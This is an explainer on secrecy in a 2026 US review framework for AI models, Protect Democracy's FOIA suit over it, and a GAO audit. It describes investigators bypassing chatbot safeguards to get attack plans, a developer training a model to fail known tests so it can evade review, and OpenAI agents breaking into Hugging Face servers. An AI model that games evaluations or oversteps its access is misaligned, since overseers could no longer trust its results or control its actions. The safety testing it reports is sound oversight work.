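Officials have not publicly defended the secrecy in any detail. The clearest arguments for it come from critics of the order who accept part of it. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), Merve Hickok, who heads the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, conceded that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing detailed questions about hacking could also help someone train a better hacking model.

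Another good reason to keep the tasks secret is that a developer trying to avoid review could train its model to fail known tasks while leaving it able to carry out similar attacks elsewhere. As PortBench showed, CAISI can publish the scores without revealing the tasks.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said the public could not scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. A test may miss an important kind of attack, or become outdated as models improve. The developer may also disagree with the testers about how serious a weakness is, and will struggle to make its case without knowing what they asked the model to do.

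The Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to check the questions without publishing them. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They are less independent of the government, because they already work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. The proposal would also take extra time and money but, unlike the order, it would give the NSA a qualified critic.

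### Should the threshold be secret?

Publishing a precise threshold could reveal what the government tests for. If the government announced that it reviews any model able to break into a certain kind of network, an attacker would learn which ability concerns it and might look for the strongest model just below the threshold. A developer could also adjust a model to stay below the threshold.

Yet much of the tailoring argument depends on the review being compulsory, because a developer can decline a voluntary one. The argument is stronger if companies feel they cannot refuse, and they have some reason to feel that way. In June, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. Campus Technology pointed out that the government can also apply pressure through contracts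 and research funding. But if the review is compulsory in practice, companies also have a stronger claim to know when it applies.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, argued for publishing part of the criteria. She pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) that US export rules have long worked this way. The government published thresholds, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. An exporter could check the key length to know whether the rules applied. De Mooy wanted AI developers to be able to make a similar prediction before they finish training a model.

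The comparison is limited because a key's length is fixed, while a model's abilities can change. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing with Ferren, noted that a model that seems unremarkable on its own can become a powerful cyber tool once someone connects it to other software. Defining a covered model too narrowly lets dangerous systems escape review, while defining it too broadly overloads the few qualified testers.

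Some rules set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. De Mooy cites 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for the previous federal threshold and 10²⁵ for the EU AI Act. Developers can calculate this amount before training begins, but she concedes that they can also plan around the threshold or improve a model after training with methods that need little computation. She therefore proposes using a public threshold as a first screen, followed by classified tests, and publishing a list of the capabilities that lead to review.

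This seems a reasonable compromise. An attacker would learn almost nothing from being told that the government reviews models able to find and exploit software flaws automatically, since the order already shows that the government is interested in such abilities. The exact score could stay secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also accepted secrecy for some details of the evaluation but saw no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". The briefings also suggest that companies may have read the framework's definition and still not know whether it covers their models.

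### Should the procedural rules be secret?

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules on deadlines, responsibilities and access to models. A few details might help a thief, such as where the government stores an unreleased model or which trusted partners have it. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. But officials could remove such details and publish the rest. Publishing a deadline or an appeals procedure also would not let a developer tailor a model's abilities to it.

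Companies and their customers meanwhile have only the government's earlier, informal reviews to guide them. By De Mooy's count, the export controls made Anthropic's models unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. According to De Mooy, that case showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out. The Brennan Center also asked what would happen if the 30 days ended before testers and the developer agreed on how to fix a problem.

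De Mooy argued that the model's release should go ahead unless the government cites a specific legal power to restrict it. She also wanted written reasons for each decision, with narrow redactions, and an appeal to a different authority. The public would receive yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, without any test questions being revealed.

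The choice of trusted partners matters to many organizations besides the developers. A bank with early access to a powerful model can look for flaws in its own software before attackers get the model. De Mooy wrote that roughly 100 organizations had access by early August, with no published criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organization does. The government could publish these criteria without naming the organizations chosen.

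The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration on 3 August asked how developers could appeal. They warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models might drive businesses and foreign governments to Chinese ones.

Secrecy about government testing predates this framework. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests either. Unlike the framework, those agreements did not set up a process for choosing which outside organizations would receive a model first.

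The agencies involved have since shown that they can publish joint work on sensitive AI matters. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA recommended ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, as described in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 2 December, ONCD, the NSA and CISA stated that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but did not say which systems were affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. These documents contained advice and reassurance, though, and officials may be less willing to publish rules that others could use to judge officials' decisions.

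### Smaller developers and policy groups

Smaller developers objected that they might have to compete under rules that only their largest rivals had read. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its discussions. According to Forlini, however, some smaller companies attended the August meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

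The framework excludes open models, so their developers avoid a review and may be able to release them sooner. But Nolan found that some developers feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval, and companies working with open models did not know whether they could submit one. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials, although their developers might not have volunteered them to the NSA.

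On 9 September, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) includes signatures from groups that often disagree, such as the small-government group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The organizations accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that secrecy could entrench the largest laboratories, and that Congress needed the framework while it worked on AI legislation.

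Others cited the secrecy as evidence against the whole arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, told Nolan the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan objected to the NSA's role and was co-sponsoring a bill to have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI. Publishing the framework would help address Thierer's complaint, but not Trahan's objection.

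### The White House reply and later events

The White House's most direct reply remained an official's August remark about not broadcasting unclassified material. The same official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The White House declined to comment when Axios reported that it would not publish the framework, and it is not known to have given the coalition a reasoned public reply.

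In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined the framework, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the administration to enforce a FOIA request for the framework. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

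The administration was more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) set out its main terms. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House announced deadlines for the companies, including one to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gave no date for publishing the June order's framework, and no release was known by early December. The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report in early February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI.

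## The lawsuit for the framework and the replies of four agencies

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August 2026, four days after a White House official said it was complete. A FOIA request obliges agencies to search their files and to name an exemption for whatever they withhold, whereas the letter that 28 organizations sent to Trump a month later did not oblige him to publish the framework. The government eventually claimed four exemptions. One applies only to classified information, although the official's August remark had implied that the framework was unclassified.

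### One request and four replies

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) went to four agencies in nearly identical letters. It asked for the text of the framework and for records showing its legal authority and which companies were or might be taking part. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

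All four agencies had some part in the government's AI reviews. ONCD handled the draft framework, and the Treasury helped design it. The designers had to consult Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models. The NSA and CISA also helped design the framework, but neither is a defendant in the lawsuit that followed.

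Protect Democracy asked each agency for expedited processing, which moves a request ahead of others. An agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite a request. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed with the court by the group's counsel, describes what each agency had done by 1 September.

| Agency | Response by 1 September |
|---|---|
| ONCD | Assigned a tracking number on 17 August and said it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources" |
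| OSTP | Said on 17 August that it could not accept requests sent as attachments; received the text in the body of an email on 25 August |
| BIS | Sent nothing itself; the government's FOIA website had confirmed the submission automatically |
| Treasury | Sent nothing |

ONCD did not mention expedited processing in its reply, so Protect Democracy treated the reply as a refusal and appealed on 18 August. It received no answer. Because OSTP objected to the attachment, its legal deadlines ran from 25 August instead of 7 August. At this stage, none of the four agencies had mentioned national security, another agency's interest or any exemption.

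ONCD's figures partly support its claim of limited resources. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) for January to March listed a backlog of 239 requests. In the following quarter, ONCD received 13 requests, processed 110 and reduced the backlog to 144. It was catching up quickly, but still had far more old requests than new ones. It also had no final FOIA rules of its own, having only proposed them in March (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026).

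These figures do not show how much of the delay comes from waiting for other agencies. Agencies' annual reports on consultations do not have to include an average or median response time, and ONCD's quarterly reports do not mention consultations. The government therefore has no official figure for how long a typical interagency consultation takes, and a requester who hears that an agency is still consulting cannot tell whether the wait is unusual.

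### The suit of 1 September

Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. ONCD, BIS and the Treasury had three days left to give a full answer, but their ten days to decide on expedited processing had passed. In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the court to order the agencies to show by 15 September that they had searched properly, and to hand over all non-exempt records by 30 September, with a Vaughn index of the rest. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order a judge can issue before deciding the whole case.

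Protect Democracy sought expedited processing on a ground that requires a requester to be primarily engaged in disseminating information and to show an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. Judges in the same court had twice found that Protect Democracy met the first condition. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the group argued that the need was urgent because Congress was about to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which GOLD EAGLE depends. It added that new models were going through the secret review, and that state legislators, investors and independent evaluators were making decisions without knowing the rules. Five outsiders, including State Senator Josh Becker of California, filed declarations in support.

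In its complaint, Protect Democracy also contrasted the government's silence with the response to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside evaluators had published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argued that researchers working on the problem could not know whether the government's review tested for it. This is a good argument for publishing the framework, though researchers might not learn this from the seven-page document, because the tests are part of the classified benchmarking process.

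The group acknowledged that preliminary injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases, but it cited cases in which judges had set deadlines so that records would arrive before the end of an impeachment trial or the national census. However, an order to expedite a request affects only how quickly the agency must process it, and the agency can still withhold whatever an exemption covers.

### An earlier case about an AI commission

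Protect Democracy's brief cites the decision in *EPIC v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, which also concerned secrecy about AI policy. Congress had created the commission in 2018 to advise the President and Congress on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued for the commission's records in September 2019.

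The government argued that FOIA did not apply to the commission because it was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in December 2019, because FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch" and Congress had called the commission an independent establishment. In June 2020, he ruled that the commission was also an advisory committee under a separate law, which generally requires such bodies to hold open meetings and make their papers available. The commission then began to meet in public. EPIC also obtained and published some of the commission's records, including a presentation on Chinese technology.

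The rulings decided whether the commission had to answer requests at all, not which documents it could withhold. Whether an agency must answer is a less pressing question in Protect Democracy's case, because both White House offices have FOIA procedures and replied to this request. EPIC's second victory depended on the advisory committee law, which Protect Democracy does not invoke in its complaint. EPIC's case is therefore a useful precedent for opening a new AI body to public scrutiny, but it helps little against a claim that a particular document is classified.

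### What the science office released

OSTP took longest to accept the request but was the first to produce records. By 15 September, three weeks after receiving the text by email, it had released 132 pages. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus obtained them from Protect Democracy and reproduced the first pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Grey boxes covered almost everything on those pages. They showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussion, but almost nothing about its content.

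Even pages like these can help a requester, because they show that records exist and who exchanged them, and a judge can ask the agency to justify each deletion. But these pages did not show how the government reviews a model. El-Mallawany told Marcus that the group would continue the case and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further records.

### The narrowed request and the October letter

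Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint status report filed with the court on 15 September. It now wanted four things:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the framework's trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The new list no longer included a request for the names of every company taking part in either programme or that officials had considered. That should have made the search and review easier.

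ONCD answered on 30 October in a letter for all four defendants, which Protect Democracy posted online with the Vaughn index. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, saying that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The most detailed account of the letter and index is in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI. The details in the table come from its account of the index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the administration declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

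| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Despite the refusal, the index gave the framework's title, length and date. It also showed that on 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, officials had begun telling laboratories which partners the government had cleared. At least some partners therefore received approval before the government had finished writing the framework.

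The index listed no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Officials may have given companies no written terms, or the search may have missed them. A requester who doubts the search can ask the court to make the agencies explain where they looked.

A single answer from four agencies helps the government, because no agency can accidentally release what another is withholding. It also makes it harder for the requester to tell which agency objected. For example, one of the 28 messages is a letter from the Commerce Department, but ONCD gave the answer. If the Commerce Department or the Treasury was willing to release something and ONCD overruled it, the joint reply would not necessarily show that.

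### Exemption 1 and the "unclassified" framework

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526. Information that is sensitive but not classified does not qualify.

According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD's letter says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording does not exactly match any of the executive order's three degrees of damage, so it does not show whether the framework is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

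The government's main difficulty is the official's August remark, which Protect Democracy treats in its complaint as an acknowledgement that the framework was not classified. That is the natural reading, since a reporter had asked about the framework, but the official was unnamed and referred only to unclassified "things". Executive Order 14409 supports the group's case more firmly, because it applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process. The order does not, however, prohibit officials from classifying all or part of the framework if the material meets the usual standard.

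The government had also claimed a need for some secrecy before October. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework* reported that the White House considered it legitimate to keep parts of the evaluation secret, and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. The framework may therefore have been partly classified from the start, for example because it described the threshold for a covered model. If so, officials could delete that passage and release the rest. Protect Democracy would have little reason to object, because it said in its complaint that it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. To withhold the remaining passages on deadlines, access and participation, the government would need to explain why they were also secret or why it could not separate them from the classified text.

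Officials may instead have classified the document after the request arrived. Executive Order 13526 allows this for information that was never officially public, if a senior official takes part in the decision or directs it. Bot Mutiny's account of the letter and index mentions neither the official who classified the framework nor the date of that decision. These details would help a judge assess whether the government followed the rules. An agency may have a good reason to classify a document late, such as discovering that it reveals more than its authors realised, but a wish to avoid embarrassment would not be enough.

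One issue is whether the government made the framework public by showing it to companies. In the Washington courts, a requester who argues that information is already public must point to an official disclosure of the same specific information, and press reports from unnamed sources do not count. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit considered reconnaissance photographs that the US ambassador had shown to members of the UN Security Council. It held that the government could still withhold them because it had never released them to the general public. On that reasoning, showing a document to a group of AI companies does not put it in the public domain.

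The other issue is whether the framework was classified when officials showed it to the companies. Under Executive Order 13526, people may normally see classified information only if they have a security clearance, have signed a secrecy agreement and need the information for authorised work. Forlini reported that several companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the current draft. If their representatives lacked clearances, either the draft was unclassified or officials broke the rules. Cleared representatives could have read a classified draft in a secure room, but that would not explain the official's remark.

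The messages to the laboratories present a similar problem, since officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email. The government could explain that it used a secure system, or that the individual names are unclassified but the full list reveals something damaging. The compilation rule in Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify such a list. The rule would be harder to apply to a short message naming a few partners, unless the message also revealed something else.

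Judges usually give substantial weight to an agency's explanation of why information is classified. They ask whether the explanation is logical or plausible, and whether other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. The August remark and the company meetings are therefore useful evidence for Protect Democracy, though neither proves that the framework was unclassified in October.

### Exemption 3 and the 2015 Act

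Under Exemption 3, an agency can withhold information that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no choice about withholding the information, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of information to withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also refer specifically to Exemption 3. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which meets these requirements, so the remaining question is whether the Act covers these records.

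The Act protects companies from some legal risks to encourage them to tell the government about cyber threats. It exempts two kinds of information from FOIA when someone shares them with the federal government under the Act, and the agency that receives them must withhold them from the public. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw or a method of getting past a security control. A "defensive measure" is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or weakness.

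A company's description of an unrepaired software flaw would easily fit this definition. The framework is a harder case because it is a government document about how officials review models. The government could argue that some passages repeat threat information from companies, which the Act might then protect. On an ordinary reading, the Act would not protect a rule about how long the review lasts.

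The list of trusted partners also does not easily fit the statutory definition. According to the index, officials derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A customer's name does not normally describe a cyber threat or a way of stopping one. The government might argue that giving selected customers early access is a defensive measure, because it lets them repair their systems before attackers get the model. But it would still have to show how the names meet the definition.

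The Act's protections expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Later extensions moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026. When Protect Democracy sued, the Senate had passed a bill to extend the protections to 11 December, while the House had passed a funding bill without an extension. A senior administration official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the Act.

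The Act states that its provisions continue to apply to information obtained under it before they expire. All 30 records date from before 30 September, so any information in them that the Act protected should remain protected after a lapse. The government has used the Act to withhold records that Protect Democracy wanted Congress to see before deciding whether to renew the Act.

### Exemption 4 and the trusted partners

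Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the government obtained from an outside source and that is privileged or confidential. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

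This exemption seems to fit the trusted-partner messages better than the 2015 Act does. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists private, since competitors could use the lists to approach those customers. The government would still need evidence that the companies treated these names as confidential. If a bank had announced its early access to a model, for example, the case for hiding the bank's name would be weak.

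It is less clear whether the government obtained the information from the companies. A developer proposed the list of customers, but the government decided which of them to approve. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York drew this distinction for emergency loans to banks, holding that Exemption 4 did not cover the details of the loans because the central bank had generated that information by making the loans. The ruling does not bind the court in Washington, and a judge there might reasonably find that a list of approved partners reveals too much of the confidential list from which officials chose them.

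The public has a strong interest in knowing who received early access. Protect Democracy's complaint warns that secret criteria could allow favouritism, and the organisation's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies. But Exemption 4 does not require the judge to weigh that interest against the companies' wish for confidentiality, so if the names meet its conditions, the agencies can withhold them despite the suspicion of favouritism.

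### Exemption 5, drafts and final policies

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal and interagency communications that the government could also withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD's letter reportedly cited three of the exemption's privileges, each with a different purpose and test.

| Privilege | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Deliberative process | Opinions and proposals that form part of a discussion before a decision |
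| Attorney-client | Confidential communications between officials and their lawyers for the purpose of legal advice |
| Presidential communications | Communications with the President, or with close White House advisers preparing advice for the President |

All three could apply to the draft executive order. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it reportedly includes a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Officials would have reason to fear that publishing such drafts would discourage frank advice. But under a requirement Congress added to FOIA in 2016, the government must also show that releasing this draft would cause a specific, foreseeable harm.

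The government identified this draft as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The answer is surprising because both programmes are in operation and the draft predates them. The government may have written no later document on the subject, or the agencies may not have found it. Legal advice does not lose its protection simply because an agency acts in line with it. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold an Office of Legal Counsel opinion that the FBI had not adopted as its own policy. Protect Democracy would have a stronger claim to the draft if officials had adopted its reasoning as the official legal basis for the programmes.

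Agencies will find it harder to withhold the framework as deliberative if it was already final. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that Exemption 5 does not let agencies keep their working law secret, meaning the rules and reasons they actually apply. The Court added in *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) that finality depends on whether the agency treats a document as its settled position. The White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, which suggests that it was final, but Forlini described the 4 August document as a current draft, which suggests that it was not. Evidence of how agencies have used the framework since then, for instance to review a particular model, could help a judge decide.

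A final document can still fall under the presidential communications privilege. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a Washington judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid. She found that the government had distributed it widely within the executive branch as policy, rather than keeping it among the President's close advisers. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about a framework that agencies and companies are supposed to follow. That directive was unclassified, however, and the privilege was the only real obstacle to its release.

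Sharing the framework with companies weakens the Exemption 5 claim more than it weakens the Exemption 1 claim. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the D.C. Circuit held that the White House had waived its privilege over documents it voluntarily showed to outsiders, but not over related documents it kept to itself. If officials showed the companies the final text of the framework, Protect Democracy could argue that they waived the privilege for that text, though not for the internal discussions behind it.

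An agency needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, and a final policy can be properly classified. So even if the government lost every argument under Exemption 5, it could still withhold the whole framework under Exemption 1 if it proved that officials had properly classified all of it.

### The next steps in court

The government must justify the exemptions, and the judge does not simply defer to ONCD's decision. Agencies usually submit a Vaughn index and sworn statements from officials who know the records. A good index describes the withheld passages closely enough for the requester to dispute them. The Department of Justice (2025) summarised a case in which an intelligence office's index linked to a public, redacted version of a letter from two senators. The index described the withheld parts as summaries and quotations of classified information. An index for the framework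 could similarly list the subjects each page covers and the exemption that applies to each passage, without revealing the passage.

The judge can also read the records in private to check whether the government could release the sections on deadlines and participation. This would take little time because the framework is only seven pages long. The judge could then order partial disclosure, ask for a better explanation or uphold the refusal in full. No ruling on the exemptions was known by early December.

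## Two congressional reports published with parts withheld

White House officials could stop CAISI's reports and withhold the framework because the executive branch controls both. They have no such power over Congress, which released two reports on AI risks in November 2026. The first came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and the second from two committees of the House of Representatives. GAO wrote one version of its report and left out sensitive details, while the committees put secret material in a classified annex.

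### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to examine how people could use commercial AI tools for malicious purposes. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026 and produced a 61-page report, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO dated the report 16 October but published it on 18 November. GAO normally lets the member of Congress who requested a report delay its release by up to 30 days, which may explain most of the gap.

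Investigators selected four of the most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They designed one scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and another about economic harm from an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users and did not tell the developers about the tests.

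GAO's online summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that all four platforms produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours of testing. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. The investigators checked the resulting plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged them largely viable.

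Some of the plans' maps were also inaccurate, some responses overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match a scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. For safety, GAO modified some of its checks and did not test every instruction. It therefore found that the platforms gave useful help with planning, but did not establish that an attack would have succeeded.

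### What GAO left out

GAO withheld the prompts, the techniques for getting past the safeguards and the detailed attack instructions. It named the four platforms but did not say which one produced which result. It labelled them Platforms A to D in random order, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO explained that disclosing the withheld details could help others reproduce the tests.

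Some people at GAO seem to have questioned whether to publish the research at all. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, describing a "rigorous internal debate" about releasing it. He thought keeping quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

GAO has no authority to classify information for the first time, but it did not need to classify the details to withhold them. FOIA does not apply to GAO, so GAO had no duty under that Act to release every separable part, and a reader who wants the prompts cannot sue for them under the Act. GAO has its own disclosure rules, which broadly follow FOIA.

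The case for withholding the prompts is strong because the techniques were common and some may still work. It is less clear whether the report should have hidden which platform did what. Naming the platforms might have shown an attacker which one gave the most usable plan, but it would also have let customers and regulators see where the worst failure occurred. The test design also favors anonymity, since each platform faced only one scenario and names would have encouraged readers to rank the platforms without enough evidence.

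### Who reviewed the draft

GAO usually sends a draft report to the agencies it has audited, and its published protocols generally give them 7 to 30 days to comment. By law, GAO may allow more than 30 days only if an agency shows that it needs the time and that the delay is likely to make the report more accurate. GAO may not delay a report on the grounds that an agency has failed to reply, although an executive agency can delay its own drafts for that reason.

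Comments on accuracy are separate from the check for secrets. If a draft contains an agency's classified or otherwise sensitive information, GAO asks that agency which parts cannot be made public. GAO can dispute the answer but cannot itself declassify the information. It may then issue a restricted report for authorised readers and a public version. It did this with a report on the Transportation Security Administration's covert tests of airport screening. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts* describes the unclassified version.

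The AI audit did not fit the usual pattern because GAO was testing companies' products, not an agency's work. Walsh said GAO made no recommendations to agencies for the same reason. The report includes written responses from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok.

It is unclear whether any federal agency checked the draft for sensitive content. GAO's summary of its findings and the main press accounts mention no such review. GAO consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander who confirmed that one of the devices would detonate, but that is different from deciding what to publish. GAO may have asked an agency informally or relied on its own judgment.

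### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed on all three points, according to MeriTalk. These limits weaken GAO's main finding less than they would weaken a ranking of platforms, because one success is enough to show that somebody can get past a safeguard. However, GAO cannot use the tests to estimate how often an ordinary user would succeed.

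Anthropic's more serious objection was that GAO had not measured uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI than with other sources. GAO could have measured it by asking a second group to plan the same attacks with only a search engine. GAO agreed that such a comparison would have value, but replied that its audit had not set out to measure whether the platforms made planning faster. Yet GAO wrote in its summary that the platforms put together existing information "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Without a comparison group, GAO has much weaker evidence for this speed claim than for its finding that the platforms supplied the information.

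OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. The investigators had combined the platforms' answers with outside sources and their own experience, so a reader might credit ChatGPT with something that a GAO employee had added. GAO referred OpenAI to additional information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. Publishing the full exchanges would show which details came from ChatGPT, but it would also reveal the methods that GAO wanted to withhold.

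OpenAI then replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. It also said that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that the new model refused the prompts that had produced them. GAO's report did not include an independent check of these results.

Walsh described a similar discussion with a company he did not name. Its representatives pointed out that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had produced harmless answers, another third had been refused, and others had led the model to suggest something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were looking for. A high refusal rate offers limited reassurance if a determined user can keep trying.

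In its response, SpaceXAI also disclosed that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which it considered less risky than free or foreign ones. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share to help the company reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could give a developer such details privately without putting them in the report.

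### The House report and its classified annex

On 20 November, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the report as the result of a joint investigation with the House Committee on Homeland Security. The committees opened the investigation in April, citing national security and cybersecurity risks from models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

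Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, all use Chinese models and supplied much of the evidence through documents, written answers and briefings. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records. The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee write in the report's foreword that they also received classified briefings and held closed-door discussions with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics.

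The table of contents lists two public annexes, one on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and one on state support for Chinese AI developers. It also lists a "Classified Annex" on page 49, without giving its subject. The public report is about 50 pages long (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), so it has room for little more than a notice or a short description of that annex. Readers can still tell from the listing that the committees hold classified material related to the report.

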